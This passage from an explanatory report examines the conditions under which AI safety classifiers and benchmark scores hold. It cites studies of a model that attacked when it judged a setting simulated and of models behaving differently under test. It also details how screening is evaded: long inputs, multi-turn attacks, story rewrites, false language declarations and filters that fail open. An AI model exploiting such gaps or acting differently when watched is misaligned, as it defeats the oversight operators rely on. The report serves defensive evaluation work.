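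Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. This advice looks sound for deciding whether a model is capable of such conduct, but it doesn't make the failure rate in a test a good estimate of the rate in use. The six OpenAI models are a reason to think such an estimate can be too high as well as too low.

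Another aim is a model that behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, which cheema calls *evaluation invariance*. Anthropic's guidance for Claude already encourages this. Awareness of being tested would be harmless in a sufficiently invariant model, but showing that a model is invariant requires comparing its behavior in tests with its behavior in real use. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between the two directly. A developer can do this only after people have started using the model, and the gap from a previous model is a poor substitute because the gap differed among the six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied.

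## What to do when an input falls outside the conditions

The Viola–Jones detector returns no boxes for a photograph of an empty wall, and usually none for a photograph of somebody covering their eyes. A reader of the 2004 paper knows that the second case can happen, but a program that uses the detector can't tell the two cases apart from the output. Missing the covered face is a *silent failure*, a wrong answer that looks the same as a right one. Publishing the detector's conditions doesn't prevent this unless something checks each input against them.

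A commercial filter used to have the same fault. Google's Model Armor service screens the inputs and outputs of language models for harmful content and for *prompt injection*, text that tries to make a model follow instructions its operator never gave. An early version of the *Model Armor overview* gave a limit of 2,000 tokens for the injection filter and warned that accuracy fell on longer texts, "but no error is returned". Google had published the limit, but a developer who sent a 20,000-token report could still get the same negative result as for a short email.

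Google added a third answer on July 28, 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. When a text is over the limit, the filter still reports any match it finds, but if it finds none, it now reports that it skipped the check. This makes sense because an attack in one part of a document is enough to justify reporting a match, but finding nothing in that part is little evidence about the rest.

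The application that receives the third answer, that the check was skipped, also has to handle it. If its code blocks a text only when the answer is "match found", it lets unchecked texts through as if they had passed, and the failure is silent again.

### When to give the third answer

*Abstention* means declining to give a verdict and passing the case on, for instance to a person or a stronger model. It makes sense when passing the case on has a lower expected loss than either verdict.

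Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $c_M$ the cost of a miss, $c_F$ the cost of a false alarm and $c_R$ the cost of passing the request on. Allowing the request has an expected cost of $p\,c_M$, and blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_F$. The classifier should therefore abstain when

$$\min\bigl(p\,c_M,\ (1-p)\,c_F\bigr)>c_R,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \frac{c_R}{c_M}<p<1-\frac{c_R}{c_F}.$$

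Suppose a wrongful refusal costs 1, a miss costs 50 and a review costs 0.4. The classifier should allow requests below 0.8%, block those above 60% and pass on the rest:

| Probability of harm | Cost of allowing | Cost of blocking | Cost of passing on | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.995 | 0.4 | Allow |
| 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.4 | Pass on |
| 10% | 5.00 | 0.90 | 0.4 | Pass on |
| 70% | 35.00 | 0.30 | 0.4 | Block |

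If a review cost more than $c_M c_F/(c_M+c_F)$, which is about 0.98 here, the classifier should never abstain. When both kinds of error cost 1, the formula reduces to a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a review cost of 0.2, where the classifier abstains if its estimated probability is between 20% and 80%.

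The table assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake. If the reviewer misses one harmful request in ten, the cost of passing the reviewer a request with a 10% chance of harm rises by $0.1\times0.1\times50=0.5$ to 0.9, which is no lower than the cost of blocking it. The cost of passing on a request therefore varies with the request, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as a function of the input, $c(x)$.

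The rule also needs the right value of $p$. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. But an estimate is good enough if it places the request in the correct band. With a review cost of 0.2, for example, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

A departure from the validity conditions is more serious because it can put $p$ in the wrong band. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the classifier is the attention probe that missed about 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. A "harmless" label lowers the chance of harm to about one in 10,000 for a short request but only to about one in 1,100 for a long one, which is almost no change.

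If a miss is as bad as 1,000 refusals, allowing the short request has an expected loss of 0.1 refusals and allowing the long one about 0.88. If a review is as bad as 0.4 refusals, the operator should allow the short request and send the long one for review. If a miss is only as bad as 50 refusals, the expected loss from allowing the long request is about 0.04, and the operator should allow it even though the probe is nearly useless on it. So reviewing an input outside the conditions is not always worthwhile, at least until attackers notice that long requests get through and start sending more of them.

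### Checking the condition directly

Length is the easiest condition to enforce because a program can count tokens exactly, with very little computation and without relying on the classifier. Google raised the injection filter's limit to 10,000 tokens in July 2025 and to 65,536 in August 2026, so fewer texts now trigger the third answer. Google Cloud sets no token limit on text that an application sends in real-time streaming mode, so developers can also use that mode for long documents.

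The token check does not cover Model Armor's filter for malicious links, which has no token limit but reads only the first 256 links in a text. The filter could therefore miss a malicious link after the 256th, even in a text well within the token limit for the other filters.

Language is harder to check. Google tested Model Armor's injection and harmful-content filters in nine languages and warned that quality might vary in others. Model Armor used to compare the language a developer declared with the one it detected, and skipped the screening if they differed. Since February 2026 it has accepted the declared language without checking. Requests with a wrong declaration are now screened, but without the warning that a mismatch used to trigger.

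### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger model

A classifier that gives a score can abstain over a band of scores. Kramár and colleagues built such a system from one of their probes and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

$$\text{verdict}=\begin{cases}\text{harmless} & \text{if } s\le\tau_1\\ \text{whatever Flash decides} & \text{if } \tau_1<s<\tau_2\\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s\ge\tau_2\end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is the probe's score, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are thresholds. The probe can classify an input as positive or negative, whereas an early stage of the Viola–Jones cascade, which the researchers cite as a precursor, can only reject an input or pass it to the next stage.

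The method chooses the thresholds by first assigning every request to Flash and sorting the requests by the probe's score. It then reassigns requests to the probe from the two ends of the list, each time choosing the end that adds less error per call to Flash avoided. The two ends can move independently, so the band of scores sent to Flash need not be symmetrical around the probe's usual threshold. The probe is right about some requests that Flash gets wrong, so some of these steps lower the error, and sending more requests to Flash helps only up to a point.

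The study reports three separate results. When about 8% of requests went to Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. At a cheaper setting, it still beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Since the probe costs almost nothing to run, that implies only about 2% of requests went to Flash, if they were of ordinary length. A combination that used the language model less than 10% of the time also had a lower miss rate than the language model alone.

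The savings are large enough to be convincing, but the gains in accuracy are less certain. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, and Kramár and colleagues chose the best settings from a curve of test results, which probably makes the combination look slightly better than it is. They also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every level of cost, so an operator should test the stronger model in this role rather than assume the most expensive one is best.

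A developer can instead train the classifier to give the third answer. In *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026), each training example is labelled "yes", "no" or "to be determined", so the model learns to recognise insufficient evidence. The developer can still add a confidence threshold. Training this way suits cases that people recognise as undecidable, but it needs examples of them, and there won't be any for a condition that nobody has noticed.

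Some guards give no score. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, output only "safe" or "unsafe". It missed 15% of a curated set of violations, but 46% of the injected instructions in AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents. Its false positive rates were similar, at 9% and 10%. An operator who saw only "safe" could not tell that the label was much less reliable on AgentDojo, and had no score on which to place a band.

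### Predicting the classifier's errors

A second model can judge the guard's verdicts even when the guard gives no score. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) gave such a model a text and a guard's verdict on it, and asked whether the verdict was right. They had in mind services that promise customers no person will read their data, so nobody can check the verdicts by hand.

They used 13 public datasets, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmless requests. Each dataset in turn served as the test, while the second model learned only from the other 12. The most accurate version was GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its instructions. The natural baseline is to trust every verdict, which is right exactly as often as the guard is:

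| Guard | Guard's own accuracy | Accuracy of the best second model | Gain in points | Share of the guard's error rate removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B) | 58% | 84.0% | 25.8 | 62% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 68% | 78.9% | 11.2 | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (20B) | 69% | 82.7% | 13.6 | 44% |

The gain was largest for the weakest guard. The comparison includes only three guards, and the two better ones are nearly equal, but a cheaper second model showed the same pattern. With that model, Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters and which the researchers trained for the task, the gains were 14.8, 8.2 and 6.8 points, from the weakest guard to the strongest.

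With only two labels, calling a verdict wrong amounts to giving the opposite verdict, which helps explain the decline. GPT-5.4 was in effect a stronger classifier correcting a weaker one, so it helped less when the guard was nearly as good. Results also varied a lot around the averages. On Qwen3Guard, the best method improved accuracy on only six of the 13 datasets.

For abstention, the second model has to rank the verdicts from most to least trustworthy. Faulkner and colleagues did this with the cheaper models, because GPT-5.4's interface did not give them probabilities. With the best rankings, an operator that accepted a 15% error rate among the verdicts it kept could keep between 37.5% and 52.0% of all verdicts. At 10%, it could keep between 23.8% and 36.1%, and would have to send the remaining two-thirds to three-quarters, roughly, somewhere else. A report of an abstaining system's error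 rate also needs to give the share of cases the system decided, because a system that always abstains makes no errors.

The scores are also unreliable as probabilities. Even in the best pairing, the second model's confidence on a new dataset differed from its actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average, so an operator can't keep the verdicts with a score above 90% and expect nine in ten to be right. Faulkner and colleagues recommend choosing the cut-off from measured error rates, but that takes labelled examples, which an operator lacks if it isn't allowed to read its customers' data.

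### Planning where the system will stop

Carmakers have to decide in advance what a driverless car will do when it leaves its operational design domain. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a manufacturer to describe how its system stays safe outside that domain, what its fallback is and what triggers a call to a human operator. Milder responses include lowering the car's top speed. The last resort is a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which reduces the risk of a crash by bringing the car to a stable stop.

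Under the regulation, a remote operator may ask the car to stop or help plan a new route, but may not drive it. The car must therefore be able to reach a safe state without waiting for a person to understand the situation or take over the driving.

Stopping has its own risks. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One proposed amendment, UNECE's *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139 (GTR)*, would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in part of the text with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". SAE, an engineering standards body, pointed out in *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026) that the draft rules did not require a report when a car stopped successfully but in an unsafe place.

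Refusing to answer can also be a mistake. If someone asks in an untested language what to do about a child who has swallowed bleach, a filter that blocks the question because it can't classify it reliably may do more harm than one that lets it through. A better fallback would be a fixed message with emergency numbers, written and translated beforehand.

A fallback can also be partial. In the architecture that Bensalem and colleagues propose for AI agents, an agent that leaves the domain switches to a restricted plan or hands over to a person. Within the domain, the system can still adjust how much freedom the agent has, which tools it may use and how long it may act before the next check. Their care robot may go down a dimly lit corridor, but only below a set speed. Similarly, an operator could let a chatbot answer a request that can't be screened, but without access to the web or the user's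 files. Before restricting anything, it makes sense to try a correction that the operator has tested, such as splitting an overlong text.

### Who bears the cost

When no correction works and no stronger model is available, the operator can block the request, send it to a person, or allow it and keep a log. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, 2% of them fall outside the conditions, and one in 1,000 of those is harmful. For the 2,000 requests in question, the choices look like this:

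| Response | Result in a day | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 1,998 people with harmless requests get no answer, and 2 harmful requests fail | Honest users outside the conditions |
| Human review | About 67 hours of work at two minutes each | The operator, its reviewers and the users who wait |
| Allow and log | All 2,000 get an answer, including the 2 harmful requests | Whoever the harmful answers hurt |

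The 1,998 people are unlikely to be a random sample of users. If the condition is that the text must be in one of Google's nine tested languages, they include everyone who writes in Hindi, Arabic or Swahili. A rule that looks cautious can shut a whole group out of the service while raising the average refusal rate by only two percentage points.

Review spreads the burden more fairly, but it scales badly, and it needs people who read the language and customers who agree to have their inputs read. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) warns that overcautious deferral can overwhelm human operators and add delay. Tired reviewers also miss more, which makes passing cases on less useful. An AI agent about to delete files can wait an hour for approval more easily than a user in the middle of a conversation.

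Logging an input that falls outside the conditions limits harm only if somebody reads the log soon enough to suspend an account or reverse an action, so it suits frequent, minor harms better than rare, irreversible ones. The developer can also use the log to see which conditions users break most often.

Operators sometimes choose this last option without realising it. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the project-wide protection inspects traffic but does not block it unless an administrator switches blocking on. Even then, if Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal error, the platform processes the request without screening it. Engineers call this *failing open*. It is a reasonable choice for a service whose users need it to stay up, but a poor one where a single miss would be disastrous. Attackers may also try to cause the error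 on purpose.

### Inputs that slip past the check

The check for whether an input meets the conditions has validity conditions of its own, and a check on subject matter has many more than a token counter. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that had been given a narrow job and told to refuse everything else. The test included factual questions from unrelated fields, asked both plainly and in wording that made them look relevant to the job. Qwen-3 (235 billion parameters) refused 99% of the plain questions but only 29% of the disguised ones, and Llama 3.3 (70 billion) refused 70% and 4%. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model refused 76% of the disguised questions, but it also refused 27% of the questions it was supposed to answer. Reminding the models of their instructions improved the results, in one case by 41 percentage points.

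Confidence bands have a different weakness, which follows from the arithmetic of a simple probe. A common way to turn a score $z$ into a probability is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A score of −2 gives a 12% chance of harm. If an unfamiliar input produces activations twice as large in the same direction, a linear probe with no constant term gives it a score of −4, and the probability falls to under 2%. The prediction is more confident even though the input is less like the training data. If that input is an attack, it falls below $\tau_1$ and never reaches the stronger model. A separate detector for unfamiliar inputs may catch some of these cases, but Bensalem and colleagues note that such a detector does not establish whether the system is still inside its operational design domain.

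Operators can measure how often this happens by also sending a small random sample of confident verdicts to the second stage. If the second stage normally handles 2% of traffic, sampling 1% of the requests below $\tau_1$ increases its workload by about half. Without the sample, operators learn only about cases that the first stage flagged as uncertain.

A second stage that reads only the same text can't reveal a purpose that the text doesn't contain. In the earlier example of 1,000 identical requests, 50 with a harmful purpose, the rule with a review cost of 0.4 would send them all to review. The reviewer's best option would then be to block them all, at a cost of 0.95 each, and the review would raise the total to 1.35 per request.

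## Publishing the conditions: a completed statement, current rules and objections

An operator can enforce a condition only if the developer has published it or the operator has found it by testing. Two short validity statements, filled in from results that researchers have reported, show roughly how much of the template today's evidence can support. The statements are illustrations that the researchers did not write or approve, and they are not a sound basis for choosing a product.

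### A statement for a probe

The first statement is for the attention probe that Kramár and colleagues trained, without long inputs, to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. On inputs that meet every condition in the table, the probe at their chosen threshold misses 10.0% of attacks, with an upper limit of 13%, and flags 0.3% of harmless requests.

| Condition | Tested range | Outside the range | Status |
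|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Attacks under 10,000 tokens | Misses 87.9% of attacks placed in very long code; no separate results for lengths in between | Another remedy: a probe that averages over ten-token windows (misses 3.0%), or training on long inputs (misses 1.3%) at 22 times the training cost |
| Number of messages | One | Misses 35.9% of attacks that unfold over a conversation | Unresolved: the windowed probe still misses 26.3% |
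| Disguise | Requests that nobody has disguised | Misses 43.4% once a language model has worked the request into a story | Unresolved: the windowed probe misses 42.5% |
| Harmless traffic | Coding requests | Flags 10.1% of harmless questions about security | Unresolved: Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text itself, flags 14.1% |
| Language | No results by language | Unknown | Unresolved |

None of these departures has a tested correction, since both remedies for length produce a different probe. The obvious correction to try is cutting a long input into pieces of under 10,000 tokens and running the probe on each. An input of 900,000 tokens would need about 90 pieces. If each harmless piece had an independent 0.3% chance of a false alarm, about 24% of harmless inputs of that length would trigger at least one. That rate might be acceptable if the flagged inputs went on to a stronger model, but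 somebody would have to test this method before the entry could change.

The row on disguise would be misleading if it were labelled only "jailbreaks", the usual name for tricks that get past a model's safeguards. The probe missed only 2.4% of attacks to which Kramár and colleagues had applied publicly known tricks, such as adding a suffix to the request. That is a smaller share than it missed with no trick, presumably because the tricks are conspicuous. The 43.4% is for attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote once as part of a story. A program that kept revising each attack in response to feedback did not do significantly better than the single rewrite.

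The 0.3% false positive rate may not hold for general chat, because all the ordinary harmless requests in the test concerned coding. Kramár and colleagues chose them deliberately to try the probe on unfamiliar traffic, since none of the ordinary harmless requests in the validation data concerned coding.

The number of test cases is the hardest entry to fill in. An appendix lists 918 short attacks in the test set, but nearly all the published miss rates fit a total of 431, of which this probe missed 43. For attacks spread over a conversation, the appendix lists 320 and the rates fit 259. Using the larger count of short attacks would change the upper limit on the miss rate only from 13% to 12%, but readers still shouldn't have to infer the size of a test from percentages.

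### A statement for a benchmark score

The second statement is for a score on HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful requests in seven categories. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one answer to each request from six models. One judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked every answer under 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Half of the sets told the judge to assess each claim in an answer separately, and the other half asked for one overall verdict. In each group, half the sets also gave the judge the role of an expert. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

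The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, so the statement has to give the score as a range:

| Condition | Tested range | Outside the range | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's instructions | 12 sets | Unknown | Correctable: give the saved answers to the judge again, at about 400 judgments for each new set |
| Judge model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Another judge gave higher rates, but with stricter wording | Correctable in the same way |
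| Mix of harms | A quarter copyright, the rest in six other categories | Depends on the mix | Correctable by reweighting, if the tester has this model's rate for each category |
| Answers per request | One, with the randomness setting at zero | Not measured | Another remedy: run the test again |
| Form of request | Text, as the benchmark words it | Images and disguised requests not measured | Unresolved |

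If a developer had used only the first set of instructions and reported 15.3%, the usual 95% interval for 400 requests would run from about 12% to 19%, which leaves out most of the range. That interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of requests but not from the judge.

Much of the variation comes from changes that look trivial. Under two sets of instructions with the same structure, the rate was 13.3% when the judge was described as an "expert in AI safety assessment" and 33.3% when it was described as a "seasoned content safety specialist". The two texts also differ in other small ways, so the job title may not be the cause.

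Marking the saved answers again allows a fair comparison between two models whose developers used different instructions. It can't establish the true rate, though, because Zhang had no human labels to show which instructions are right. Zhang concludes that current benchmarks are "under-specified", which is a weaker criticism than calling them inaccurate.

The judge's instructions matter far more for some models and some harms than for others. GPT-4.1's rate stayed between 3.2% and 5.2% across sets of instructions, while the average model's rate varied by 13.4 points. The rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points, and no other category's rate varied by more than 5.4. Copyright requests are a quarter of the total, so this would move the overall rate by about ten points and account for most of the average model's variation. The rate for chemical and biological requests varied by only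 4.3 points, but that is not small relative to their average rate of 5.5%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the six models in the test, so it judged its own answers. It looked safer than GLM-5, a Chinese model, under some instructions and less safe under others. The single-judge results can't show whether it favoured its own answers. A full statement would list this self-judging as a separate entry.

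### What developers publish now

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed publishing models with *model cards*, short documents that describe a model's intended use and its test results under different conditions and for different groups of people. Many developers now publish a longer document, a *system card*, which also covers the safeguards around the model.

Public reporting still leaves out much of what a validity statement needs. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the results, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the fields in the paper's scheme filled in. Programs extracted much of the data and may have missed some settings, so an empty field doesn't prove that a developer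 never published the setting.

Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model–benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of the groups. When both a developer and an outside tester reported a result, the outside testers filled in 16.6% of the settings and the developers filled in 0.0%.

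Reuel and colleagues' remedy is a standard record that software can read. It traces every score through five levels: a family of benchmarks, a collection, a benchmark, a part of that benchmark and a scoring rule. For example, a reader who sees that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, can learn that the figure is accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500. The record also flags missing settings and conflicting results. They accept incomplete records because they think demanding every field would put people off, as they believe it did with earlier checklists.

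Documentation for commercial products fills in parts of the template. Google's documentation on text length in Model Armor gives the condition, the measure, the range and the behaviour outside it. A complete entry would also need the miss rate and false positive rate below the limit, and the test that produced them. Google also warns that it hasn't tested some languages, which is honest but doesn't give an operator in Nairobi much to act on.

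Anthropic's figures on Claude Mythos 5.2 fill in different fields. They show how often the model's awareness of being tested shaped its choices, and so measure how often the test broke one of its own conditions. They leave out the error rate when that condition is not met, which is the gap cheema complained about.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 13 of the AI Act comes closest to making validity statements compulsory. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, providers of high-risk AI systems must supply instructions for use. The instructions must state the level of accuracy that the provider tested and that users can expect, along with "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. They must also cover the system's expected lifetime, its maintenance, and foreseeable misuse that could endanger people. They need to include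 input data specifications and performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate".

The harsh backlighting that Viola and Jones mention is the kind of circumstance Article 13 is meant to cover. But a provider could apparently comply by naming backlighting without saying how many more faces the detector misses. The article also does not expressly require the provider to add that a slower normalisation helps.

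The duty covers only high-risk systems. These include programs for emotion recognition and remote biometric identification, but probably not the filter on a general-purpose chatbot.

It doesn't apply yet, either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets the start date at December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those two, and August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. It eases the rules partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but one meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A provider that sells an older system only to private customers, and never significantly changes its design, might therefore never have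 to write the instructions.

### The code for general-purpose models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter came from working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. Signatories commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, a result has internal validity if the test measured what the testers think it measured, and external validity if it also holds in real use.

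Besides disclosure, the code requires signatories to narrow the gap between test and use in advance. They must test the model with the kind of software and tools it will have in its expected use, and draw out its abilities as skilfully as the relevant misusers would. They must also minimise the risk that the model deceives the testers. If they rely on a safeguard to keep a risk acceptable, they must test that safeguard under attack and consider how likely its effectiveness is to change.

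This is a better standard than Article 13 for anyone worried about evaluation awareness or missing tools. But signatories send their full reports to the EU's AI Office, so a customer that builds a product on the model may see only a summary of the conditions, or nothing at all.

### Voluntary guidance on testing

The nearest equivalent in the United States is a draft guide, NIST's AI 800-2. NIST released the initial version on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. International guidance published in July still cited that initial draft.

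The draft asks evaluators to qualify their claims, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) strongly supports this. It also recommends running each task several times and systematically varying the wording, data formats and technical environment. In more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, the Princeton researchers found that AI agents often handled real faults, such as a service that failed to respond, but had trouble when someone rephrased the instructions.

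Their argument for repeated runs applies to validity conditions. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time may fail on the same tasks every time or on different tasks in each run, and a single run can't show which. If the same tasks fail every time, a developer can look for what they have in common and write a condition that excludes them. If different tasks fail in each run, there may be no condition to write, and the developer can only tell users the success rate.

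*Best Practice*, the July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, asks outside evaluators to define what they measure and acknowledge what they leave out. Nine countries and the EU drew it up. It also asks evaluators to record the model version, the settings, whether the safeguards were on, and which company served the model, because the same model can perform differently across providers.

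Two of its recommendations would have filled gaps in the HarmBench statement. Evaluators should check a judge model against human judgments on a representative sample, and they should run several trials per item, since answers can vary even with the randomness setting at zero. The guidance also recommends reporting any remarks by the model that it is being tested, and notes that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

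But the network's guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do. It leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. A tester could borrow much of the method to publish conditions for a refusal rate, but that use would be outside the guidance's scope.

### Limits without corrections

None of Article 13, the Code of Practice and the network's guidance expressly calls for a statement of which limits a user can correct. The Princeton comment covers NIST's draft practice by practice without mentioning this, and the scheme in *Evaluation Cards* has no category for it. The closest provision is Article 13's requirement to describe "maintenance and care measures", which concerns keeping the system in working order.

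The omission does little harm for a benchmark score, because a competent tester can usually work out that a new judge can score the saved answers. It matters more for a product, because a hospital that reads "accuracy falls on dark images" has to guess whether brightening the images would help. A wrong guess may make the results worse, as happened when a plausible change of scoring made the attention probe flag 44% of harmless long inputs. The instructions need only add any correction the provider has tested, with both error rates before and after. Providers who had tested none could say so.

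### Helping attackers

An attacker who read the statement for the probe would learn to send long inputs. This is a serious objection to publishing it, but how much secrecy helps depends on how hard a weakness is to find.

The probe misses 88% of long attacks, so someone who happened to try one would probably succeed the first time. Keeping this weakness secret therefore gives very little protection. A rewording that works only once in 1,000 tries is much harder to find, and a published example would save an attacker nearly all of that effort. Honest users mostly need to know about weaknesses like the length limit. A law firm that screens long contracts, for example, needs to know the limit but not the text of a working attack.

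A developer can therefore publish the broad conditions with their error rates and share the successful attacks only with auditors. The Code of Practice already has similar tiers of access. Signatories give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it. Qualified outside evaluators get deeper access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards.

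Tiered disclosure only partly answers the objection. Some conditions are useful to both customers and attackers. A company in Delhi needs to know that a classifier misses more in Hindi, but anyone with a translation program could use that fact to evade it. Customers also have to trust an auditor about whatever they can't see. When a remedy exists, the developer can install it before publishing the condition, as software companies do with security flaws. No such remedy exists for the conversations row in the probe's statement, so a developer might reasonably give that miss rate to customers in confidence and leave it out of the public version.

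### Shifting the blame to users

A developer could write "English only" in a validity statement and then blame anyone harmed after writing in Swahili. Similarly, if HP had printed "requires adequate light on the face" on the box in 2009, it could have blamed customers for the webcam's failure.

The reply is to require evidence and a fallback for every exclusion. HP would have had to test its webcam on people with different skin tones to give evidence for its condition on light. The fallback could have been a message that the camera had lost the face, with advice on where to put a lamp. Article 13 helps a little, since a provider has to describe the risks of misuse it can reasonably foresee, even if it didn't intend that misuse.

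The share of real use that falls outside the conditions also matters. Conditions that exclude 0.1% of a filter's requests leave out only unusual cases, but if they exclude 40%, the product has a defect, even if the statement presents it as a condition of use.

Even so, the fallback may be a refusal, which would disadvantage the same users again. Contracts and courts will determine who is liable for a failure outside the conditions, and a clearly written list of exclusions could well help the developer's legal case more than the user's.

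### Too many conditions to list

Text can vary in more ways than anyone can list, whereas most problems with a picture of a face arise because the face is tilted, turned, dark or partly covered. For example, before Zhang's experiment, few people would have thought of the judge's job title as a condition of a safety score.

Developers can deal with this by stating what they tested and treating the rest as unknown. Sometimes they can also estimate how much the unknown part matters. Suppose Zhang's 12 sets of instructions were a random sample of those a tester might write. A thirteenth set would then have a 2 in 13 chance (about 15%) of giving a rate outside the range of the first 12, because each of the 13 is equally likely to give the highest rate or the lowest. Zhang wrote the instructions to a plan, so the figure is only rough, but "13.3% to 37.5%, with perhaps a one-in-seven chance that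 new instructions fall outside" is much more informative than "15.3%".

The reply is impractical for operators. Every request is new in some respect, so an operator who blocked whatever the developer hadn't tested would block nearly everything. Operators have to accept most unlisted variation and rely on random samples of real traffic, which miss rare problems. Listing more conditions won't entirely solve this problem.

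### Going out of date

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026), published on June 30, 2026, compared five approaches to protecting models from attack, testing them on seven models. A new version on November 10 included a notice that errors in the evaluation code had left the experimental results unsupported, though a theoretical result still stood. Readers may have relied on the experimental results during the four months between the two versions.

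Version numbers and expiry dates are the usual ways to deal with stale information. The Code of Practice requires signatories to provide a version number, a date and a list of changes whenever they update their frameworks. They must also review their frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner after events such as a serious incident. The international network recommends numbering evaluations so that readers can tell a design change from a bug fix.

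Mitra's readers needed a way to look up whether the result still stood. An expiry date 12 months away would not have helped them. *Evaluation Cards* has a field that marks a model or benchmark as maintained, deprecated or superseded, but developers fill it in voluntarily, and it doesn't apply to individual results.

Some statements should expire on an event instead of a date. The probe reads the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a new version of Flash could immediately make every figure in the probe's table wrong. The figures may also become wrong without any announcement, because a company can change how it runs a model without changing the model's name. An operator can detect large changes by regularly testing the classifier on the same 100 attacks. This would reveal a jump in the miss rate from 10% to 88%, but a rise from 10% to 13% would be indistinguishable from random variation.

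### Readers who ignore the statement

Few people read instructions, and a chatbot user will never see the conditions stated for its safety filter. Software can check some of these conditions for the user. If the statement gives the length limit in a standard format, the operator's program can read it and send longer texts elsewhere. A website that ranks models could block comparisons between HarmBench scores whose judges had different instructions. Reuel and colleagues' tool already flags differences in how testers ran the same benchmark.

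Such automated checks work only on fields that somebody has filled in, and most records currently have gaps. The conditions must also be ones a program can measure. A program can easily count tokens, but no field in a standard record can tell it the purpose of a dual-use request. Conditions like that must be stated to a person who can act on them, usually the engineer who chooses the classifier or the manager who approves it. These readers are more likely to read five rows than fifty, so the developer should list the most harmful departures from the stated conditions first and provide the full list for automated checks.
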